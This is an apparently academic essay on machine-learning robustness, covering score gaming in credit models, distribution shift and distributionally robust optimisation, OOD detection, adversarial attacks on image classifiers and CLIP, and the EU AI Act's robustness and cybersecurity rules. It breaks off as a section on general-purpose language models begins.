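Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600. Applicants can buy extra points for €10 each without becoming any more likely to repay, and the loan is worth €500 to them. Anyone with a score of at least 550 can reach 600 for no more than the loan is worth to them. Suppose 500 applicants have scores of at least 600 and 5% of them would default, while another 100 have scores between 550 and 599 and 20% of them would default. If those 100 all buy the points they need, the default rate among borrowers rises from 5% to 7.5%.

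Gaming makes this model more accurate. Of the 100 additional borrowers, 80 repay, so the model's errors on this group fall from 80 wrongful refusals to 20 defaults. Whether the shift is harmful depends on the loss function. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as turning away a good customer, its loss on these applicants rises from 80 units to 200. If a default costs less than four times as much, the bank is better off.

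The bank could respond by raising its threshold to 650. Only applicants with a real score of at least 600 would then find it worthwhile to buy the missing points, so the bank would lend to the same 500 people as before anyone gamed the model. But those with real scores between 600 and 649 would have to spend up to €500 to get a loan they used to get without buying points, and any who didn't know the trick would be refused. Freiesleben and Grote give a similar example, in which a credit model is fair at first but later charges marginalised groups higher interest rates because more privileged applicants have learned to game it.

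With the threshold at 650, nobody has a reason to change their behaviour again, so the distribution stops shifting. Freiesleben and Grote note that such stable states exist in theory but only under very demanding conditions. The bank would have to know what points cost and what a loan is worth to each applicant.

It is doubtful whether a gamed loan application is an adversarial input, because the applicant wants the loan whether or not granting it is a mistake. An applicant might also raise their score by paying off a debt, which actually reduces the risk of default. To discourage gaming but not paying off debts, the bank has to know which changes affect whether applicants repay the loan. Freiesleben and Grote point out that this is a difficult problem of causal inference.

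### Application domains that include attackers

A developer can turn an attack into an ordinary input by redefining the application domain. Suppose the manufacturer of the deposit machine describes its inputs as "containers that customers bring in, including any altered to get a larger deposit". The bottle with the sticker is then part of the stated conditions, and misclassifying it is an ordinary error. Freiesleben and Grote allow for something similar when they discuss training choices for a model whose developers assume from the start that its environment will be adversarial.

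This approach is natural for a spam filter, because a domain without spammers who try to evade the filter would be useless. But it creates problems for testers. If one bottle in 1,000 has a sticker, a machine that misclassifies every stickered bottle loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the supermarket would need a separate minimum requirement for altered bottles, just as a factory would for smeared parts.

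The other problem is the sampling rule. Testers can collect the altered bottles that customers bring in today, but people designed those to fool older machines. After the new model goes on sale, people will design new stickers around its weaknesses, so no sample collected beforehand can represent them. Testers could hire people to attack the model instead, but they would then need a threat model and a worst-case test, even though the attacks would no longer officially count as deviations.

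### One formula for all three

Since every attack or odd object changes the distribution in use at least slightly, it is tempting to treat everything as distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote do this when performance is the target: in their framework, natural changes, attacks and the effects of the model's own predictions are all changes to the distribution that the model meets in use. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns this idea into a way of training models:

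min over f of max over Q in U of R_Q(f).

U is the set of distributions that the developer wants to prepare for, usually all those within a certain distance of P. The developer then trains the model to minimise its risk under the distribution in U where that risk is highest. The result depends on which distributions U contains.

In the simplest case, U contains every possible mix of known groups. The worst mix for the scratch detector contains only red parts, on which it is 60% accurate, so training would concentrate on those parts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks, but only after adding stronger measures than usual to stop the networks from memorising their training data.

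Developers who don't know the relevant groups can let U contain any distribution that makes some inputs more common and others less so, up to a limit. Let w(x) = q(x) / p(x) be the factor by which an input becomes more common, and limit the variance of w under P to ρ. For a classifier with an error rate of r, the highest possible error rate is then

r + √(ρ × r × (1 − r)),

provided ρ is no larger than (1 − r)/r. For the deposit machine, r is 0.02. If ρ is 0.25, the highest possible error rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.09, so merely changing how often each container occurs could cost as much accuracy as the new camera did.

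The formula is useful for estimating the worst-case error rate but gives little guidance for training. For error rates below one half, the worst-case error rate rises with r, so the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a more general version of this result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Without information about which changes are plausible, training for the worst reweighting amounts to ordinary training.

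Reweighting also can't produce inputs that P excludes. Developers can include those by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into another. If no input may move by more than ε, the highest risk over U is the same quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. If only the average distance is limited, the same limit allows every input to move by 0.01 or 1% of them to move by 1. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017) penalised this distance in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* and obtained guarantees for small changes. Adversarial training and preparation for some natural shifts are therefore versions of the same optimisation problem.

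OOD inputs fit the formula less well because it keeps an input's original label when it moves the input. If U were large enough to turn a photograph of a glass bottle into one of a thermos flask, training would reward the model for classifying the flask as a glass bottle. Developers could add a "decline" option and a rule for when to use it, but they would still have to decide which images count as bottles and which as flasks, because the distance doesn't determine that.

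Concept shift causes a similar problem. Developers could let U include label changes, for example on up to 5% of inputs. But without further restrictions, the worst case would add five percentage points to the error rate of every model that is right on at least 5% of inputs, so those models would rank the same as they do on ordinary accuracy. To prepare for a buyer who accepts hairline marks, developers have to know that the labeling rule for hairline marks might change.

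With DRO, the developer also has to choose the size of U, and a model trained for a very large U may perform worse under the conditions it actually encounters. DRO produces a model but no alarm, so it doesn't help a supermarket decide whether to adjust a camera, reject an object or look for someone selling stickers.

### Why one detector can't replace another

Detectors for single inputs and tests for whole batches miss different kinds of deviation. Suppose a detector's scores on normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an operator compares the average score of 10,000 new inputs with that of 10,000 old ones. The z-score is the difference between these averages divided by its standard error, which is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. The table shows how well the detector separates deviant inputs from normal ones, and the average z-score the deviation would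 produce.

| Deviation | AUROC for single inputs | z-score for the batches |
|---|---|---|
| One flask, of a kind that scores 5 higher on average | 0.9998 | 0.04 |
| Every input scores 0.1 higher | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| Five attacked bottles that score like ordinary ones | 0.50 | 0 |
| A buyer accepts hairline marks, and the photographs stay the same | 0.50 | 0 |

The detector almost always ranks a flask above an ordinary bottle, but one flask barely changes the average of 10,000 scores. A small change to every input is easier to detect in the average than in individual inputs. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would flag about 6% of the shifted ones, a difference that looks like chance when inputs are checked individually. But the average of 10,000 shifted scores would have a z-score of 7, which would occur by chance less than once in 100 billion comparisons.

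The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not find the five attacked bottles either. Whatever they look like, they can change the share of inputs below any given value by at most 5/10,000, or 0.0005. For two batches of 10,000, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the cumulative frequencies is at least

1.36 × √(2/10,000) = 0.019.

Attackers would have to replace about 190 of the 10,000 inputs to produce a gap that large by themselves. If they replaced only five in 10,000, the operator would need nearly 15 million inputs in each batch before the resulting gap of 0.0005 reached the threshold. By then, more than 7,000 attacks would have taken place.

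Detectors designed for attacks can also miss unfamiliar objects. Feature squeezing, for example, does not flag the thermos flask if the model classifies it as a can in both the original and the simplified image.

Attackers can adapt to an OOD detector as they do to other detectors, even though most attacked images are unusual. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested OOD detectors that already had defences against attacks. The attacks altered normal images to look unfamiliar to the detector and unfamiliar images to look normal, with changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Almost all the detectors then had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing and means that they usually scored unfamiliar images as more normal than normal ones. Earlier tests had missed this because they used weaker attacks or smaller changes.

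Attacks in both directions are realistic. A customer might alter an aerosol can so that the deposit machine accepts it, and a vandal might put stickers on the shop's bottles so that the machine rejects them. The researchers trained their own detector on attacked images of both kinds, and it did much better than the earlier ones.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers to have provably low confidence on unfamiliar images and on everything within a small distance of them, without losing much accuracy. This makes it harder to pass off an unfamiliar image as a familiar one, but doesn't stop anyone from making a familiar image look unfamiliar.

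### Dividing deviations by intent

Standards and laws often use two categories instead of three. The German standards institute's specification for robust AI, DIN SPEC 92001-2, is an early example. According to the summary in DIN's *Robust AI*, it separates mathematically optimised disturbances, such as those in a targeted attack, from natural signal disturbances and other data quality problems. Wang and colleagues report that the specification calls resistance to these "adversarial robustness" and "corruption robustness", and that the latter includes distribution shift.

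This division is useful in practice because developers who expect attacks need a threat model, and DIN's risk assessment begins with one. But some deviations don't fit either category well. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph of a thermos flask has no disturbance or quality defect. The specification also places rotated images under corruption robustness, although an attacker could try every angle and submit the one that works. The same picture would then count as a natural disturbance or an attack depending on who rotated it.

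The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Article 15(4), on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness in the Act concerns unintended causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Distribution shifts and noise therefore belong under 15(4), and adversarial inputs under 15(5).

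They object that this artificially splits a concept that EU law had already defined. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers any event that could damage or disrupt information systems, whether or not someone intended it. The conflict matters in practice because Article 42(2) of the AI Act presumes that systems certified under the Cybersecurity Act meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. This suggests that the broader definition applies. The AI Act is also internally inconsistent. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, includes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness".

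The objection is a convincing criticism of the drafting, but the split does less harm in testing, because providers of high-risk systems have to meet both paragraphs and need different tests for accidents and attacks anyway. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates Article 15 into a list of checks, including drift detection for changes in the data and adversarial testing for attacks. None of the checks is specifically for unfamiliar inputs, though stress tests with unusual cases and a fallback to human control would cover some of these inputs.

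The division matters more when someone has to decide how much protection is enough. Nolte and colleagues point out that "as resilient as possible", in Article 15(4), is a stricter standard than "resilient", in Article 15(5). They suggest this may be because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. An applicant who makes extra transactions to game the score acts deliberately, which points to 15(5). But the applicant is entitled to apply for the loan and to move the money, so may not count as an unauthorised third party exploiting a vulnerability. Article 15(4) could apply instead, because it mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people, and the bank's supplier would then face the stricter standard.

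Article 15(4) also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it explicitly covers only systems that keep learning in use. Nolte and colleagues argue that fixed models aren't exempt, because a feedback loop can lower their accuracy and Article 15(1) requires all high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Systems that follow the Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet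 the corresponding legal requirements, so the standards will largely determine what "resilient" means in practice.

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in 2023. After missing two deadlines, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It keeps the AI Act's narrower definition of cybersecurity as protection against malicious third parties. Its section on adversarial testing covers assumptions about what the attacker knows.

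The standard for robustness is harder to trace. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate requests. *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, describes a draft on accuracy and robustness that was open for comment until January 2026. But in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, the draft with that number is titled "Transparency", and no other European draft on the list mentions robustness in its title. The list includes only major projects, so the robustness material may have moved to a draft it omits or to one with a different title.

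## Why a model can be robust to one kind and fragile to another

The manufacturer of the deposit machine could retrain its model until the sticker on the glass bottle no longer fools it, but the new model might cope no better with the next change of camera. Researchers have tested hundreds of image classifiers and found that robustness to one kind of change usually doesn't carry over to another. The exceptions help to separate explanations that would otherwise all fit the results.

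### From artificial changes to natural ones

Blurring a photograph or adding noise to it takes a few lines of code, whereas collecting and labelling photographs from a new setting is expensive. Artificial changes would therefore be a convenient test if they predicted how well models handle natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used unmodified images, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set, household objects at unusual angles, and frames from videos. The artificial changes included gradient-based adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog.

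More accurate models tend to do better on most tests, which can make two tests look related when they aren't. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by comparing effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after a change is above or below what is typical of models that started equally accurate. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt test set, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for attacks was −0.05, which is close to zero.

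Training on far more data helped most on natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case on the rebuilt test set, a model trained with 300 million extra photographs lost 7.5 points, while a typical model would have lost 8.6. Another network trained on the same photographs did slightly worse than expected from its original accuracy.

The researchers also tested models on sets of 20 similar video frames, scoring each model on its worst frame. On two collections, adversarially trained models were 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than expected given their lower starting accuracy. But among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the worst frame by 8.5 points on one collection and 0.7 on the other. It was more successful on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, where one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points more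 accurate than expected and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, but similar failures occur in newer ones. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* tested six versions of CLIP that other researchers hardened against attacks. They were about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on ImageNet-A, the photographs chosen because they fool ResNet-50 (34%), and on objects with misleading words attached (32%).

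### Resistance to attack after a shift

The resistance to attack that a model gains from adversarial training can also weaken when its inputs shift. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 models on 23 kinds of shifted images. Under attacks limited by the ∞-norm, accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet compared with attacks on unshifted images. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 models.

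| Model | Original images | Shifted images | Original images, attacked | Shifted images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, built for corrupted images | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Small network with standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| The most attack-resistant model on original images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

CARD-Deck led a public ranking for corrupted images and is the most accurate of the three on shifted images, but it has almost no resistance to attacks. Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, likewise found that existing methods for coping with shifts leave models vulnerable to attacks. The shifts reduced the ordinary accuracy of the model in the last row by 17 points and its accuracy under attack by 26 points.

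For most shifts, a model's accuracy under attack on shifted images was linearly related to its accuracy under attack on the original images. Li, Wang and colleagues extrapolated this relation to a hypothetical model that no permitted attack could fool on the original images. They predicted that, after a shift, it would correctly classify only 66% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 43% of attacked ImageNet images.

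A newer model casts doubt on the second figure, the predicted 43%. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the beginning, using a very large collection of web images instead of ImageNet. Its accuracy under attack averages 49% on four natural test sets that Li, Wang and colleagues also used. The comparison is rough, because the 43% also covers corrupted images, but it suggests that the limit came from the training methods and data of the time.

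### Image-text models

CLIP makes it possible to compare two models of similar design with very different training. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested several versions against classifiers trained on ImageNet. These are the results for one architecture, ViT-B/16:

| Test | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 66.9% |
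| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| Sketches | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| Attack with query access, up to 8/255 | 75.5% | 42.8% |
| A wrong class name written on the image | 80.1% | 45.6% |

CLIP is far better than the ImageNet classifier on renditions and sketches but far worse in the last two rows. Its lower starting accuracy explains only part of its disadvantage under attack, since it keeps about 64% of its ImageNet accuracy under the query attack while the classifier keeps about 90%. The gap almost vanishes when the attacker has full access to the model, where one strong attack reduced the classifier to 0.7% and CLIP to zero. CLIP is vulnerable to written class names because it was trained to connect pictures with words, whereas an ImageNet classifier mostly ignores the words.

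Wang, Xie and colleagues' comparison shows what happens when developers try to make a model less vulnerable to attacks. TeCoA and FARE, the methods used to make the six hardened versions in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, briefly train a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet images. The versions below were trained against changes of up to 4/255, which is also the limit in the last column.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Household objects | ImageNet, attacked |
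|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

(The zero comes from a higher-resolution version of the same model.) TeCoA lowered accuracy by less than one point on ImageNet but by 51 points on ImageNet-A, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have thought the protection barely reduced accuracy.

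The narrow training data may be at fault, rather than the attacks used in training. A milder version of TeCoA raised accuracy on ImageNet to 80.1% but lowered it to 32.5% on ImageNet-A, as one would expect if the model had specialised in ImageNet's photographs. Training CLIP briefly on the same images without attacks would help to show whether the data or the attacks are responsible, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

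ΔCLIP avoids most of the damage. But it is also a larger model with different training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from training on attacks from the start. Adversarial training may also not be the reason it scores only 46.1% on ImageNet-A, since OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained without attacks on a different 400 million image-text pairs, scores 46.5%.

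More recently, *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) described a defence that transfers resistance to attack from one CLIP model to another. Across 15 datasets, the defence beat earlier ones both under attack and on unaltered images. Protecting a model therefore doesn't require losses as large as those in the TeCoA and FARE rows.

### Random changes cancel out, but chosen ones add up

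Part of the reason that noise tests reveal so little about attacks is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 features, such as pixel values, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀.

It answers "glass" if the score is positive and "plastic" if it is negative. A certain glass bottle scores 1. Now change every feature by 0.01, either up or down, so that each change moves the score by 0.001. If the directions are random, most of these movements cancel out, and the total is typically about

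√10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose every direction so that the score falls:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

The bottle's margin of 1 is ten times the typical effect of the noise and a tenth of the effect of the attack. The chance that random noise brings the score to zero is less than one in 10²¹, so no realistic number of noisy test images would reveal the problem. The attacker needs only a tenth of the full change, 0.001 per feature, to bring the score to zero. The attacker also doesn't need to know every sign. With the full change and only 55% of the signs guessed correctly, 1,000 more features change in the harmful direction than in the other, which also moves the score by 1. This may partly explain why attacks designed for a substitute model so often work on the real one.

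The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of features. That ratio is 100 here, and it would be 10 with only 100 features. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the same contrast in real neural networks. Random noise needs a very large variance to fool a typical network, because the boundary between two answers is far away in most directions. But for practically any image, the boundary is very close in a few directions.

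The arithmetic is less helpful for natural shifts, because a new camera doesn't alter pixels at random. If it makes every feature 0.01 larger, the effects on the score cancel exactly when the model has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative weights. With 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative weights, the score moves by 1, which is the bottle's whole margin. So a model can pass a noise test and still fail after a uniform change in brightness, depending on which patterns it uses.

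### Patterns that people don't notice

A model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit such patterns. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a classifier gave a randomly chosen label, and then relabelled the image to match. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". But a new classifier trained on these images alone got 63% of unaltered test images right, where guessing would give 10%. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

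This would explain how a model can be both accurate and fragile. The patterns are reliable as long as the photographs come from the usual source, so using them makes sense if accuracy is the only goal. But an attacker can reverse them without visibly changing the photograph.

Yin and colleagues found in the same year that a model's robustness to a change in an image depends on how fine-grained the change is. They split images into low frequencies, which describe gradual changes across the picture, such as the brightness of the sky, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail. Suppose one change makes every pixel in a row 8 steps brighter, and another makes alternate pixels 8 steps brighter and darker. A model that averages neighbouring pixels removes the second change completely but leaves the first unchanged. Training on noisy or attacked images has a similar effect. In Yin and colleagues'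 experiments, it made models more accurate on images with high-frequency corruptions such as noise, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies.

Li, Wang and colleagues' results broadly fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 9 points when they added Gaussian noise, 30 when they added fog and 32 when they changed the contrast. The success of an adversarially trained model on paintings may have a similar cause, since a painting keeps an object's shape but loses the fine texture of a photograph.

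Frequency can't fully explain the difference, though. One adversarially trained model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, although such models should do well there. Models trained with some elaborate kinds of image editing had similar but milder problems. Two models can both resist attacks and still respond very differently to the same noise, depending on details of their training.

### How adversarial training can favour backgrounds

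Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on cues that stop predicting the right answer after a natural shift. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which often accompany it, such as the water in the background of most waterbird photographs.

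Their argument is easiest to follow with two features. Let c describe the bird and b the background, and suppose that in the training data both are 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A model could use the bird alone, with the score c, or both features equally, with the score (c + b)/2. The scores are identical on every training image, so ordinary training does not favor either.

An attacker can change c and b by a total of ε, measured by the 2-norm. The largest possible effect on the first score is ε. On the second it is

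ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71ε,

because the attacker has to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore prefers the model that uses the background. But if a waterbird then appears on land, c is 1 and b is −1. The first model still gives a score of 1, while the second gives 0 and has no idea.

Under the 1-norm, the attacker can move the second score by at most 0.5ε, so adversarial training favours using the background even more strongly. Under the ∞-norm, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, and neither model has an advantage. But if the background feature b is 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1, a model with the score b/3 fits the training data equally well, and the attacker can move its score by only ε/3. Adversarial training would then favour this model, which ignores the bird altogether.

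Moayeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple linear models, then tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers on five image datasets, some of which separate objects from their backgrounds. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was larger after training with the 2-norm than with the ∞-norm, as the theory predicts.

Moayeri and colleagues also found a case where strengthening a cue unrelated to the right answer in the training data made models more accurate under attack, provided the cue was still present in the test images. This complicates the previous explanation. If attacks worked only because models rely on such cues, strengthening one should have made the models easier to attack. They concede that backgrounds, the cue in this case, may differ in kind from the faint patterns that attackers exploit.

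It is harder to say how much of the damage in practice comes from relying on backgrounds. CLIP's sharp drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A after TeCoA and FARE could come from this reliance or from narrow training data. One adversarially trained model relied more on backgrounds than its ordinary counterpart but still beat it on paintings and sculptures, where the backgrounds are often missing or unusual. Relying on backgrounds does hurt performance, but only when the shift separates the background from the object.

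### What broad training data cover

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training images came from the web, which is full of them. Those images probably included many drawings of canoes, for example. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a drawing of a canoe is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on it.

CLIP is vulnerable to attack for the same reason. Even hundreds of millions of training images cover a negligible share of the altered images an attacker can choose from, and almost none of the images on the web were made by searching for CLIP's mistakes. Adding more ordinary images therefore covers more natural variation but doesn't protect the model against an attacker who searches for its mistakes after training. Adding attacked images to the training does protect it, as ΔCLIP shows.

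Wang, Jia and colleagues looked for direct evidence that CLIP's training data overlap with the natural test sets. OpenAI hadn't released the data, so they used a public collection that was part of it. When they removed test images that closely resembled images in this collection, CLIP's accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test set but rose on a set of artificially restyled images. They concluded that at least some of CLIP's apparent robustness to natural shifts comes from training on similar images. This evidence is only suggestive, because images with close matches on the web may also be easier to classify.

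Whether familiarity counts as robustness depends on the question. If the application domain contains only photographs, a sketch is a deviation, and a model that handles sketches retains its performance even if it does so because it saw them in training. A supermarket chain that plans to use three kinds of camera benefits if the model has already learned from all three, but it shouldn't expect the same success with a fourth kind that produces quite different pictures.

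The size of a dataset is also a poor measure of what it covers. Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and on subsets of its classes. The smaller sets lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness, which is how much better a model does after a shift than its original accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. That might explain why 300 million extra photographs helped one network and not another, but their experiments don't settle it.

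### Right answers and recognising the unfamiliar

These explanations don't cover the thermos flask, for which every available label is wrong. Handling it requires a different ability, which a model's accuracy can't measure.

A simple construction proves the point. Take any classifier and add the same number c(x) to all of its logits for an input x, using a different number for each input. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one on every image, including shifted and attacked ones. But the energy score that some detectors use becomes

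E_new(x) = E(x) − c(x).

Depending on the choice of c, the score can separate every thermos flask from every bottle or be useless for telling them apart. Two models can therefore be equally robust to every shift and every attack on their answers, even if one detects unfamiliar objects perfectly and the other can't detect them at all.

In real models, better features often help with both tasks. But a change in training can improve one ability and damage the other, as happened with outlier exposure and with the most advanced training methods in Krumpl and colleagues' tests. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats performance after a shift and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as separate questions when it analyses the effects of resistance to attacks.

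Tramèr's proof that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier is compatible with this separation, because it assumes that an attacked input started out as one with a right answer. If thermos flasks are a new class to the model, a photograph of one is not a slightly altered photograph of a bottle, so the proof doesn't cover it. Recognising an unusual input and classifying it correctly are closely linked for altered versions of familiar things, but largely independent for new classes.

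### When robustness carries over

In Taori and colleagues' study, ordinary ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on the rebuilt one almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and their accuracy on household objects nearly as well (r² = 0.95). The correlation of −0.05 for attacks is compatible with this because it measures only what remains after that common trend is removed. A developer who picks the more accurate of two ordinary models will usually also get the more accurate one after a shift, but can't expect extra robustness to attacks to improve accuracy under the shift any further.

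The trend has exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes cases in which models that do better before a shift do worse after it. Li, Wang and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained models, the trend was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A than for most other shifts. The trend holds only when both tests measure the same thing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack on the original images had no evident relation to accuracy under attack on the shifted ones.

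Noise and attacks are more closely related than the arithmetic about random directions might suggest. Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a model which makes any mistakes at all in noisy images must have mistakes close to clean ones. The classifier with 10,000 features shows why. Its bottle has a margin of 1, and the nearest input with the wrong answer is at a distance of 0.1, measured by the 2-norm. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature causes errors with probability μ, this distance is

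d = σ × z(μ),

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so σ is 0.043. A typical noise vector of that strength has a length of 4.3, but the nearest mistake is 43 times closer. To push it out to a distance of 0.5, the developer would have to reduce the error rate in the same noise from 1% to less than one in 10³⁰. Ford and colleagues similarly conclude that one form of resistance to attack requires practically no errors in strong noise.

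The formula also explains why a test with weak noise can miss a weakness that stronger noise makes measurable. With σ = 0.01, the bottle is ten standard deviations from an error, so the test finds nothing, although an attacker still needs to move it only 0.1. Ford and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training improves accuracy in Gaussian noise and that training on noisy images helps against attacks. They therefore recommend testing every new defence on corrupted images, because a defence that brings no improvement there may only be masking gradients.

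Resistance to one attack carries over to another if the permitted changes are similar. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models that resist changes under one norm tend to resist larger changes and changes under other norms, with r² above 0.7 in every comparison. Resistance to colour changes was also well correlated. But on CIFAR-10, resistance under the ∞-norm was unrelated to resistance to attacks that slightly bend the image. One model ranked 70th against the attack it had trained for, but third when the ranking included shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, mainly because it did so well against the unfamiliar attacks.

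A wider margin is the most natural candidate for a property that helps with several kinds of change at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure the margin as the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer. In their experiments, wider networks had larger average distances and were also more accurate on ordinary test images, but their theory gives no bound on errors after a distribution shift. A model with a large average distance can also have many inputs that are easy to attack. If half the inputs are at a distance of 2 from a mistake and half are at 0.01, the average is about 1, but an attacker will use the inputs at 0.01.

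Training the deposit machine's model against small changes to pixels should also help with a grainy picture from a cheap camera, because both are small, fine-grained changes. There is much less reason to expect it to help with the bluer pictures from the new camera, and none to expect it to stop a large printed sticker. Training on photographs from many cameras should help with the next camera, but somebody can still search for a sticker that fools the model. A manufacturer that wants both kinds of protection should probably combine varied photographs with attacks during training, as ΔCLIP does, and then test each kind separately.

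Even if a model was tested on the right kind of change, the result may not hold when that change is stronger than in the test. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that one model's advantage over another can disappear when a shift becomes only slightly stronger, and that this also happens with large pretrained models. A model that does better than another at half brightness could therefore do worse at a third, so a shop with dim lighting needs results measured at its own light level.

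## General-purpose language models, whose application domain is hard to state

Developers train a language model on a vast collection of writing to predict how texts continue, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can translate a letter, correct a computer program or plan a holiday, and companies sell such models for almost any task. This makes it hard to say what would count as a deviation from the model's application domain.

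### The missing-domain argument

Robustness can't be measured if a chatbot's developer states no conditions for its use, because deviations are departures from stated conditions. It also can't be measured if the developer says the chatbot is for any text. Every input then belongs to the domain, including attacks and messages in obscure languages, so every mistake is an ordinary mistake rather than a failure of robustness.

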